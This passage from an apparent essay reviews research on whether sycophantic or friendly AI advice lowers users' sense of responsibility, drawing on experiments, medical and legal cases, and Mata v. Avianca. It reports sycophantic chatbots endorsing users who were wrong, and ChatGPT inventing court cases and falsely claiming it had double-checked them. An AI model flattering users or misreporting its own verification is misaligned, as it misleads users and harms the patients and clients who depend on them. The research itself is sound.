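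Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

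| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The figures are the estimated effects of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one. Participants who had received criticism were also more likely to apologise or admit fault in letters to the other person (75%, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement).

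The first experiment varied tone and agreement separately, so their effects can be distinguished. Agreement had a large effect on how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends. Making the reply warm and human-like rather than neutral and machine-like had no significant effect on either. If the same holds for the doctor, "you were right to discharge him" would affect the doctor about as much in a neutral tone as in a warm one.

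Neither rating directly measures how responsible participants felt. The repair questions were about whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. People who agree presumably accept some responsibility, but those who disagree may think they did nothing wrong. A doctor, for example, can believe that discharging a patient was right and that she is fully responsible for the decision.

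Cheng and colleagues used criticism as the comparison, with no neutral condition, because participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people contrite. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, giving both the same instructions about tone. Among 1,099 people who discussed a conflict, the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. In a separate three-week study, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood and more inclined to act on its advice than people with the neutral one, but no more certain of their views.

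The influence also does not seem to depend much on trust. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less than people without the banner did, but felt about as much in the right and were about as willing to make amends. The results do not rule out a small benefit from the banner, of up to 0.2 standard deviations, but they fit poorly with the idea that a friendly assistant influences people by seeming trustworthy. The banner did not change how understood people felt, and that feeling may be closer to the real cause.

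### From quarrels to professional decisions

An AI assistant can very easily be sycophantic about a quarrel, because the user is its only source of information and no test can settle who was right. An assistant helping a doctor, by contrast, has the patient's chart, and lab results can contradict both of them.

Sycophancy may do less harm when an assistant also has something to add besides approval. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing an investment portfolio, forecasting the stock market and sharing money. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI before deciding. The AI was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the AI ended up 0.22 standard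 deviations closer together than those who did not. On tasks with correct answers, the chat improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened the convergence but did not drive people further apart than having no chat.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users already expect some flattery, correct for it and use the information that remains. That is encouraging for doctors, but the study's participants had only just formed their leanings, and a doctor would find it harder to give up a discharge date already promised to the family. Using the AI also made participants more confident that they had chosen well. The study measured choices and confidence, so it can't show whether anyone felt less responsible.

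However, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help could keep novices from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task. Novices may be unable to do what Conlon and Schwardmann describe, and a junior doctor with an unfamiliar antibiotic is something of a novice too.

The findings about quarrels probably apply best to the period after a doctor has made a mistake. She then has to work out whether she did wrong, what she owes the patient and whether to tell anyone, which is much like the question Cheng and colleagues put to their participants. She also has a career to protect, so she may be even keener to hear that she did nothing wrong. This is a guess, since nobody in these experiments was answering for professional work.

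### When guilt helps and when it only hurts

Reassurance after a mistake matters partly because guilt can do good. Psychologists have often found that people who feel guilty want to apologise and make amends, but *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt* points out that this happens only if they consciously recognise that they are responsible. People can also escape guilt by playing down the harm or deciding that the victim deserved it. An assistant that tells a doctor "anyone would have missed it" gives her an excuse she would otherwise have to come up with herself.

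A survey of doctors in training suggests that accepting responsibility for a mistake affects later practice. In *Do house officers learn from their mistakes* (2003, a reprint of a 1991 paper), Wu, Folkman and McPhee asked 254 hospital doctors about their most significant mistake, and 114 replied. The patient had suffered serious harm in 90% of cases. Doctors who accepted responsibility and discussed the mistake were more likely to report constructive changes in how they worked, while those who blamed an excessive workload were less likely to. In *How house officers cope with their mistakes* (1993), Wu, Folkman and McPhee add that doctors who accepted responsibility also suffered more distress, and that those who coped by avoiding the matter tended to make defensive changes.

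These surveys are unusually relevant because accepting responsibility is close to feeling responsible. But the doctors described their own behaviour, fewer than half of those surveyed replied, and conscientious doctors may both accept responsibility and improve without one causing the other.

Guilt does little good when there is nothing to put right. In *Regret among primary care physicians*, doctors described 29 cases in which their first diagnosis differed from the final one. Better care could realistically have prevented harm in only about a third of the cases, yet 27 of the 29 doctors expressed deep regret. Like Williams's lorry driver, many were suffering over something they could hardly have prevented. Such feelings can last. A sonographer quoted in *Obstetric sonographers’ second victim experiences following diagnostic error* still thought about her mistake fifteen years later.

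Guilt can also make care worse. A resident in *Female residents experiencing medical errors in general internal medicine* missed the early signs of septic shock in a patient who died that night. She then felt so responsible and so frightened that she saw as few patients as she could that day and cried in the toilets between them.

Part of the difference may lie in whether people feel guilt or shame. According to *Integrating Guilt and Shame into the Self-Concept*, guilt usually concerns a specific act that a person could do differently next time, while shame concerns supposed flaws in the whole self, which seem much harder to change. A doctor who feels guilty might think "I should have ordered the test", while one who feels ashamed might think "I'm a dangerous doctor". However, *A Comparison of the Social-Adaptive Perspective and Functionalist Perspective* reviews evidence that shame can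 also lead people to make amends. Still, the distinction suggests that reassuring people about themselves after a mistake can be valuable, as long as it doesn't change the judgement of the act.

Colleagues sometimes offer reassurance without excusing a mistake. The trainee surgeons in *Surgical residents as "second victims" following exposure to medical errors*, a study at a Nigerian hospital, turned to fellow trainees who were empathetic and didn't judge them, but who still corrected their errors. For most of the trainee doctors in *Residents' responses to medical error*, coping depended on both reassurance and opportunities to learn. An assistant could be similarly warm and partly reassuring by telling the doctor, "Leaving out the test was a mistake, and you can still call him back for it today. It doesn't make you a bad doctor."

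### Two hard cases

Suppose the kidney test has come back normal, but the doctor hesitates to send her patient home because another patient of hers once died after going home. The assistant tells her that the result is normal, the dose is within range and nothing in the chart is a reason to keep him. She worries less and perhaps feels less responsible. She also makes a better decision by sending him home, because he has no medical reason to stay. Reassurance therefore seems acceptable in some cases even when it makes the user feel less responsible.

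If she asks the same question a fourth time, though, a fourth "yes" gives her no new information. Halldorsson and Salkovskis's distinction is useful here, because by then she needs help bearing the uncertainty that remains. The assistant could acknowledge that the earlier death makes this discharge hard and suggest that she talk to a colleague.

Now suppose that nobody has done the test, and the assistant's summary reads, "Renal function: no concerns identified." This is true in a sense, because nobody has looked, but it relieves the worry that would have made her order the test. A rule that told assistants to sound serious when the stakes are high would allow this summary, since it contains no warmth, no praise and no "I".

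The dry wording might even make it more persuasive, because a line that looks like a laboratory report can easily seem objective. In the second of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophantic replies had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective. The researchers measured that impression but did not vary it, so other differences between people may explain the result. "Renal function: not tested since Monday" would be just as dry and would prompt her to order the test.

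## Whether feeling responsible improves decisions

A line saying that nobody has tested the patient's kidneys might work however responsible the doctor feels, but the third premise of the argument about tone is that users who feel less responsible check less and decide worse. Most of the evidence for this is indirect, because researchers usually make people accountable by telling them they will have to justify what they did, then count their errors without asking how responsible they felt.

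### Omission and commission errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence. It leads to two kinds of mistake. An *omission error* is failing to notice a problem because the machine did not point it out, as when the assistant never mentions the missing kidney test and the doctor overlooks it. A *commission error* is following a machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when the assistant recommends discharge and the doctor signs although the chart shows a rising fever.

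In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both with a simplified flight simulator. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and gauges. They pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events. These students knew the gauges and map were always right but the aid was not. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

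Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.2. Those with the aid also followed 3.9 of its six wrong instructions. Even so, they responded correctly to more of the 100 events (89 against 84), because the aid was usually right.

In three further studies, Skitka described imaginary emergencies and told people exactly how reliable the automated and ordinary readings were. When people could see both, they showed no general preference for the automated ones. She concludes that people make commission errors mainly because they stop looking, rather than because they see contrary evidence and dismiss it.

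The students with the aid also rated whether it "allowed me to off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of at least 0.44. This fits the third premise, but the students may have been describing how much of the monitoring they left to the aid rather than how responsible they felt. A student who leaves the gauges to the aid will miss whatever it misses, even if she would accept all the blame.

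In another experiment, with 144 students, Skitka told some of them that they must verify the aid's instructions, and added the word "Verify" to the instructions half of them received. Neither measure reduced errors. Training that described the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to 2.6 out of six, compared with 3.8 under ordinary training, but did not reduce omission errors. Adding a second crew member affected neither kind of error, although two people might have caught more errors or each left the checking to the other.

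### Being accountable and feeling accountable

In the best-known test of accountability with automation, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) also used a flight simulation and, as Cummings describes it, required participants to justify their strategies and results. Accountable participants made fewer omission and commission errors and performed better overall. What people are accountable for seems to matter. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, reports that automation bias fell when participants were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A doctor who is accountable only for how quickly she frees up beds has no extra reason to order a kidney test.

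*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar experiment, in which 52 students had to identify enemies in a simulated battle using an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Wilkins (2019) reports in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* that accountability reduced errors and improved performance in this experiment too.

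These experiments show that imposed accountability can improve decisions, but not that it does so by making people feel responsible. A participant who expects questions may check the gauges just to avoid embarrassment. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly a simulator that contained opportunities for both kinds of error, and imposed accountability on some of the pilots. But here the imposed accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors, whichever group they were in. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, likewise found less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable.

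The pilots provide some of the best support for the third premise, because better performance was associated with feeling accountable rather than with the instruction. The instruction may have added little because professional pilots already feel very accountable. But the feeling was not randomly assigned, so changing how accountable a pilot feels might not change how he flies. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check their instruments more, and pilots who have just checked everything may report feeling more accountable as a result.

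People can also change their behaviour without a change in how responsible they feel. Wilkins had 40 people share resources with an automated partner in a computer game. Half expected an interview afterwards, while the others believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared and how they scored, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. With so few people and eleven outcomes, this is weak evidence, and being prepared for an interview is only a rough substitute for feeling responsible.

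The near-zero correlation between felt responsibility and reliance in Hinds and colleagues' robot experiment (r = −0.06) suggests that the two can also vary independently. That makes sense, because a responsible person would consult a better-informed partner. Feeling responsible for a discharge might lead the doctor to ask the assistant more questions and follow more of its answers.

### What people answer for, and to whom

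Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, point out that intelligence analysts can be accountable for how they reached a conclusion (*process accountability*) or for whether it was accurate (*outcome accountability*). Similarly, a hospital review panel can ask a doctor what she checked before signing, or ask only what happened to the patient.

A panel that looks only at outcomes would pass a careless discharge that ended well and might condemn a careful one that ended badly. It also gives the doctor no specific step to take, whereas a panel that asks about her checks gives her a reason to order the test. But thoroughness is easier to fake than a good result. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, people held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than people held accountable for their reasoning,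 and the gap grew over time. Forecasters find out whether they were right, though, while a ward doctor may never hear what happened to a patient after discharge.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's experiments in the 1980s explain much of why accountability helps. As Wilkins summarises them, people who expected to justify their judgements gave less weight to what they heard first and thought in more complex ways. But when people expected to justify their views to someone who disagreed, some just shifted their views. A review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999) found that accountability generally helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks.

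The ward example illustrates both conditions. If the doctor doesn't know what the panel thinks, she has to prepare for any objection, including one about the kidney test. If she knows that the head of the ward wants beds emptied, the easiest way to prepare is to discharge the patient. If she learns of the review only after signing the discharge, it is too late to order the test before he leaves, and she has a strong reason to look for arguments that she was right.

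An assistant's reminder that "this decision is yours" has the advantage of coming before the decision. But it does not specify anyone who will question the user or anything in particular to check, so it is closer to Skitka's "Verify" prompt than to an interview.

### Recent experiments with AI advice

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested something like that reminder on 96 licensed physicians in China. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases. After each diagnosis, they saw one from GPT-5.2, with an explanation, and could revise their own if the two differed.

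Before starting, most physicians read a statement about who would be responsible for the diagnoses. One group had full responsibility, and another shared it equally with the AI's developers. A "dynamic" group got cues about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI. The control group got no statement. Liu and Wu measured accuracy and the gap between confidence and accuracy, which ranges from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

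| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Physicians told that they were fully responsible were about as accurate as those told nothing, although with 24 people in each group the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Perhaps physicians assume they are responsible unless told otherwise. Sharing responsibility may have reduced accuracy, as the third premise predicts. The equal group was less accurate than the full group (p = 0.047). It was also less accurate than the control group, but that difference just missed significance (p = 0.07).

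The dynamic group fits the premise less well. It was 12.5 points more accurate than the control group, but its physicians agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the control and full groups did, and they tended to take less of the credit afterwards. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt, which is different from how much credit they took. Still, if the dynamic group had done better because its members felt that the diagnoses were more their own, one would expect them to claim more credit. The cues may have worked simply by making physicians recheck the cases where a second look was useful.

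This kind of cue would not have helped with the pneumonia patient. The doctor wants to discharge him and the assistant recommends it, so nothing would draw her attention to the missing test.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help and showed some of them explanations of its recommendations. The explanations made the AI's workings seem clearer, which was associated with fewer cases of people switching from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. But the explanations also led people to attribute more responsibility to the AI and to trust its competence more, and both were associated with more such switches. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often people accepted a correction from the AI.

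Of these experiments with AI, this one comes closest to testing the third premise, and the result supports it. But Matschak and colleagues randomised the explanations, not the sense of responsibility, so the link between holding the AI responsible and following it is a correlation. People may have held the AI responsible because they had followed it. Participants also rated the AI's responsibility, and a user can hold the AI more responsible without feeling less responsible herself.

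Money is another way to make people care about being right. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked questions about small visual details in films and let some people consult an AI that was nearly always wrong. In one experiment with 843 people, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. Among people with access to the AI, these stakes reduced requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six questions, raised the share of right answers from 11% to 16%, and raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8%.

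People without the AI were right about 27% of the time with or without money at stake, so the incentive offset only part of the harm from using the AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) also reports that incentives reduced overreliance and improved the joint performance of people and AI. Payment gives people a reason to be careful, but it doesn't require them to justify their decisions and may not make those decisions feel more like their own. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants also risked little by ignoring the AI, because it was nearly always wrong. The doctor's assistant is usually right, so ignoring it can lead to mistakes.

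### When an extra override helps

In a hypothetical example, an assistant recommends discharging 100 patients and is wrong about ten of them. Twenty patients have no recent kidney test, including eight of the ten who should stay in the hospital. Three doctors could handle these patients differently.

| What the doctor does | Unsafe discharges | Needless stays |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 10 | 0 |
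| Keeps back 20 patients on a hunch no better than chance | 8 | 18 |
| Tests the 20 without a recent result and keeps back those who fail | 2 | 0 |

The doctor who follows a hunch makes 26 mistakes instead of ten, and the one who orders tests makes two. Both may feel deeply responsible, but only the tests supply information the assistant lacked. The hunch just replaces the assistant's judgement with a worse one.

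When there are two options and the errors are equally bad, an override helps on average only if the advice is more likely to be wrong than right. If one error is worse, the threshold changes. For example, if an unsafe discharge is five times as bad as a needless stay, keeping a patient in hospital is worthwhile once the chance that discharge is unsafe exceeds one in six. Acting on the hunch would still do more harm than good on average, because the patients it picks out have only a one in ten chance of being unsafe to discharge.

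In practice, people's overrides of AI advice often seem no more reliable than hunches. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice on 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%. Even if every override of wrong advice led to the correct answer, participants would have been right on about 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had always followed the AI's advice.

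That experiment also compared several ways of presenting the advice. With one of them, participants followed more of the right advice (77% instead of 68%) but caught less of the wrong advice (35% instead of 44%). By the same calculation, their accuracy rose from about 62% to 67%, because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. A researcher who counted only the uncaught errors would have concluded that this presentation made people careless.

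Such results are common. According to *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people with an automated aid typically perform somewhere between how well they would do alone and how well the aid would. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that people who judged tutors' responses with an AI's help were mostly less accurate than the AI, which was right 80% of the time. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out that to improve on an AI, a person has to follow its right recommendations and override its wrong ones. Feeling responsible might motivate someone to try this, but she would still need a way to tell which recommendations are right.

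The gap between AI and human accuracy can be very large in medicine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

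If the system and a physician made their errors independently, only the system would be right in about 53 of every 100 very hard cases, and only the physician in about six. A physician who always preferred her own diagnosis would therefore lose nearly nine right answers for each one she gained, or between four and five in the emergency cases. The ratio would be worse if they tended to get the same cases wrong. An override is also harder to get right here than in a choice between two options, because her alternative can be wrong even when the system is wrong.

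We cannot tell from this comparison how physicians would do with the system's advice in front of them. They might override it only when they recognise that their own diagnosis is solid. A doctor on a ward can also examine her patient and notice that he is more confused than yesterday, which no simulated case would reveal. Still, the figures show that a message could make doctors feel more responsible and override the system more often, leaving patients worse off.

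### Defensive choices

Heavy responsibility can also change what the doctor is trying to achieve. She may be sued over an unsafe discharge, but she will rarely face a complaint for keeping a patient a week longer than needed. If she expects to answer only for the unsafe discharge, it is safest for her to keep nearly every patient in hospital. Liu and Wu are similarly concerned that placing most of the liability on individual clinicians may make them defensive and harm their work with AI.

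In one of Skitka's imaginary emergencies, participants had to decide whether to shut down a nuclear reactor when a computer and the gauges disagreed. They leaned much more strongly towards a shutdown if leaving the reactor running could endanger people's health, regardless of how reliable the source recommending it was. That may well be sensible for a reactor, where wrongly leaving it running could be much worse than wrongly shutting it down. But it suggests that raising the stakes changes which mistake people try to avoid, without necessarily making them better at weighing the evidence.

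The effect of feeling responsible also depends on the audience. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* predicts that teachers will check AI output more carefully if they expect competent colleagues to ask about their reasoning, but may become defensive if the audience is punitive or cares only about results. Fear can also stop people from working well, as it did for the resident who felt so responsible for a patient's death that she avoided other patients.

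The choice that is easiest to defend can be the less cautious one. In a hospital that treats the assistant's recommendation as the standard of care, a doctor has to justify overriding it but can cite it in her defense if she follows it. If the assistant recommends discharge, feeling responsible for the decision may therefore lead her to discharge the patient, even if she has noticed that the kidney test is missing.

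## Medicine, law, finance and the armed forces

In Yazan and colleagues' quiz, anyone who believed the chatbot's wrong answer missed out on ten pence. A doctor, lawyer or military officer who acts on bad advice can lose their career, and knows this before deciding. Professional duty might therefore protect them from effects that a friendly tone has on volunteers. But professionals work quickly and from habit, and someone who uses an assistant every day has far more chances to stop checking it than someone who uses it once in an experiment. The studies and court cases from these fields provide more evidence about accountability and reliance than about felt responsibility or tone.

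### What doctors believe and what jurors reward

The doctor treating the pneumonia patient is accountable to her hospital, her licensing body and possibly a court for the decision to discharge him. A patient who sues in the United States or Germany generally has to prove that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach injured him (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*).

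Doctors mostly tell researchers that responsibility stays with them. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, physicians said they were still accountable even though they did not fully control how the AI systems worked. One psychiatrist in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said that if a colleague trusted a machine and the patient then died by suicide, it was "still the psychiatrist's fault". A British doctor in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, who signs the treatment orders, was less sure and wondered how much of the blame for wrong advice "falls on the developers".

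The doctors gave these opinions about who should be accountable in interviews, not while treating patients. A doctor can hold them sincerely and still feel, at the end of a long shift, that the assistant has cleared the patient. Most of the health professionals in *Bridging perspectives* also thought they should keep responsibility for final decisions, but the reason they gave, limited trust in AI, is more worrying. If that is the real reason, some of them may feel less responsible as the systems improve. This would support the second premise's link between trust and responsibility, although the trust would come from the systems' accuracy rather than a friendly manner.

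Clinicians' opinions of an AI system are also a poor predictor of how much they rely on it. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they had strongly disagreed at first. Like a persona, a label changes how advice comes across without changing what it recommends, so the first result gives some reason to doubt that tone alone would sway radiologists.

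Liu and Wu's experiment with 96 physicians is more relevant to responsibility, because it varied what the physicians read about who would be accountable for their diagnoses. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy before they saw the AI's advice. So telling physicians that they shared responsibility with the AI's developers did not seem to make them diagnose carelessly, and any harm came from how they handled the advice.

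The physicians who shared responsibility were the least accurate group, but they also tended to find the task less demanding and the collaboration more effective. The most accurate group, which received cues about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, reported similar ease. A doctor's comfort with an assistant is therefore a poor sign of how well she is using it. Inexperience is unlikely to explain these results, since four in five of the physicians had used AI tools for at least six months. But the cases came from a licensing examination, and Liu and Wu acknowledge that they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt.

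Some clinical tools have hardly any tone to vary, such as the one the psychiatrists discussed, which flags patients at risk of suicide. The physicians in Liu and Wu's study instead read explanations written by a general-purpose language model, and these could have been warm or cold.

A doctor may also think about how a jury would judge her decision. Legal scholars had predicted that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI advice, because courts tend to favour standard care and an AI system might recommend something else. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the test with new American participants and added German adults and physicians, since German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

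Participants read about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer. Her physician consults the hospital's usual AI system about her chemotherapy, and the system recommends either a standard or a nonstandard dose. The physician accepts or rejects the advice, and Ella suffers harm in every version. Participants imagined deciding a lawsuit and rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. Sorting the average ratings by the dose Ella received separates the effect of following the AI from the effect of giving standard care.

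| Dose given | Physician's response to the AI | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted its advice | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Rejected its advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted its advice | 5.16 | About 6.1 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected its advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Among the American adults, following the AI added 0.42 points whichever dose the physician gave, while giving the standard dose added only 0.29. Among the German physicians, the AI's support had the largest effect when the dose was nonstandard, adding about three quarters of a point. Among the German adults, it made a clear difference only when the dose was standard.

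A doctor who imagines facing a jury therefore has some reason to follow her assistant's advice, so accountability could increase her reliance on it. The psychiatrists were also wary of the legal risk of acting against a tool's recommendation. This reliance may even be good for patients when the advice is as accurate as that of Microsoft's diagnostic system. It is bad for the pneumonia patient, because the assistant's recommendation to discharge also gives the doctor a legal defence for following it.

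The defence might not work in her case, because a jury would learn that the kidney test was missing and that the doctor could have ordered it. Ella's physician, by contrast, chose between two doses and overlooked nothing. The differences in the table are modest. Every average is above the midpoint of 4, so participants tended to find the physician's decision reasonable even when it went against both the AI and standard care. Tacconelli and colleagues also excluded more than two in five participants because they failed attention checks or did not finish.

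### Mata v. Avianca

Lawyers have an unusually explicit duty to check their legal claims. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a document to a federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the claims. The rule also applies to people who represent themselves. Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) gives a detailed account of the best-known breach involving AI, which occurred in *Mata v. Avianca*.

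Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart struck his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had little access to federal cases through his firm's research service, so he used ChatGPT. He first told it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline, then asked for cases that supported the argument. Judge Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up". A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court.

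Schwartz also asked ChatGPT about *Varghese*, one of the invented cases. In the part of the exchange that Mondaq reproduces, ChatGPT replied that the case was real. When Schwartz asked for its source, ChatGPT apologised for the confusion and said that, "upon double-checking", it had found the case on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. According to the ABA Journal, it also assured him that the other cases were real and "can be found in reputable legal databases".

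ChatGPT's claim to have double-checked is reassurance about the assistant itself, the kind that seems most likely to lower felt responsibility. ChatGPT had checked nothing. In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (May 2023), the programmer Simon Willison called the claim a "flat out lie", since ChatGPT had no ability to double-check. He puts some of the blame on the pronoun "I", an anthropomorphic cue that encourages people to ask a chatbot questions about its own workings that it cannot answer.

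It is doubtful, however, that these assurances caused the filing. In an affidavit of 25 May 2023, Schwartz wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which suggested that it had misled him before he used the cases. In a declaration of 6 June, he said that he had questioned ChatGPT only after Castel threatened sanctions on 4 May, two months after the filing. By then, he said, he strongly suspected that *Varghese* was fake, and the confident reply confirmed his suspicion rather than easing it. Castel did not establish when the exchange took place, but he held the changing story against Schwartz.

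Schwartz's testimony suggests a different cause. He had never used ChatGPT before and assumed it was "like a super search engine", which is plainly a tool. According to the argument about tone, someone who sees an assistant as a tool will feel fully responsible for using it. Schwartz misjudged what the tool could do, and said he never thought it could make up a case.

Schwartz did look for the full text of *Varghese*. He couldn't find it and told himself that it might be unpublished or hard to get. Skitka concluded from her experiments that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they stop looking, but Schwartz looked and explained away his failure to find the case. The judge did not believe all of this, and found that Schwartz had seen enough to suspect the cases were fake and had consciously avoided finding out.

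LoDuca is the person in the case who most resembles a user with a trusted AI partner, though he relied on a human, Schwartz, his colleague of more than 25 years. He declared under penalty of perjury that the filing was true without reading any of the cases in it, and reviewed it mainly for flow and grammar. When the judge ordered him to produce the cases, he passed the order to Schwartz and signed what came back. He testified that it "never crossed my mind" that the cases might be bogus. Decades of working together had led him to trust Schwartz without checking, the same effect that a friendly assistant could have on a user according to the argument about tone.

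In the May affidavit, as Willison quotes it, Schwartz blamed himself for not confirming ChatGPT's sources. He wrote this while facing sanctions, so it doesn't show how responsible he felt in March. In June 2023, Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, and wrote that the record would look "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the problem when Avianca first questioned the cases.

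### Sanctions and rules since Mata

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about documents in which generative AI had invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools and does not consider the problem a major one. Even so, the cases logged in 2026 make up nearly 60% of the database. A separate British count, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

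These numbers are a weak guide to how professionals behave. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The database, which Charlotin calls a work in progress in *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers only decisions, so it leaves out fake citations that no court has noticed. More lawyers are also using AI. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms, used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. More use and fewer cases suggest that each use has become less risky. But fake cases are the easiest errors to find, and Hicks warns that AI also produces arguments that subtly hurt the client.

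AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who filed invented material were most often using chatbots. Chatbots are also the tools most people have, and many chatbots could not look up cases, so this is weak evidence that their conversational style was to blame. Specialised legal research tools, which do retrieve real documents, also make errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites error rates of 17% to 33% from a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues.

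Courts have become harsher about false AI citations, especially towards lawyers who avoid responsibility after the mistake is discovered. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had been dishonest about citing four invented cases and committed other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). A federal judge in New York ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. He had given those lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

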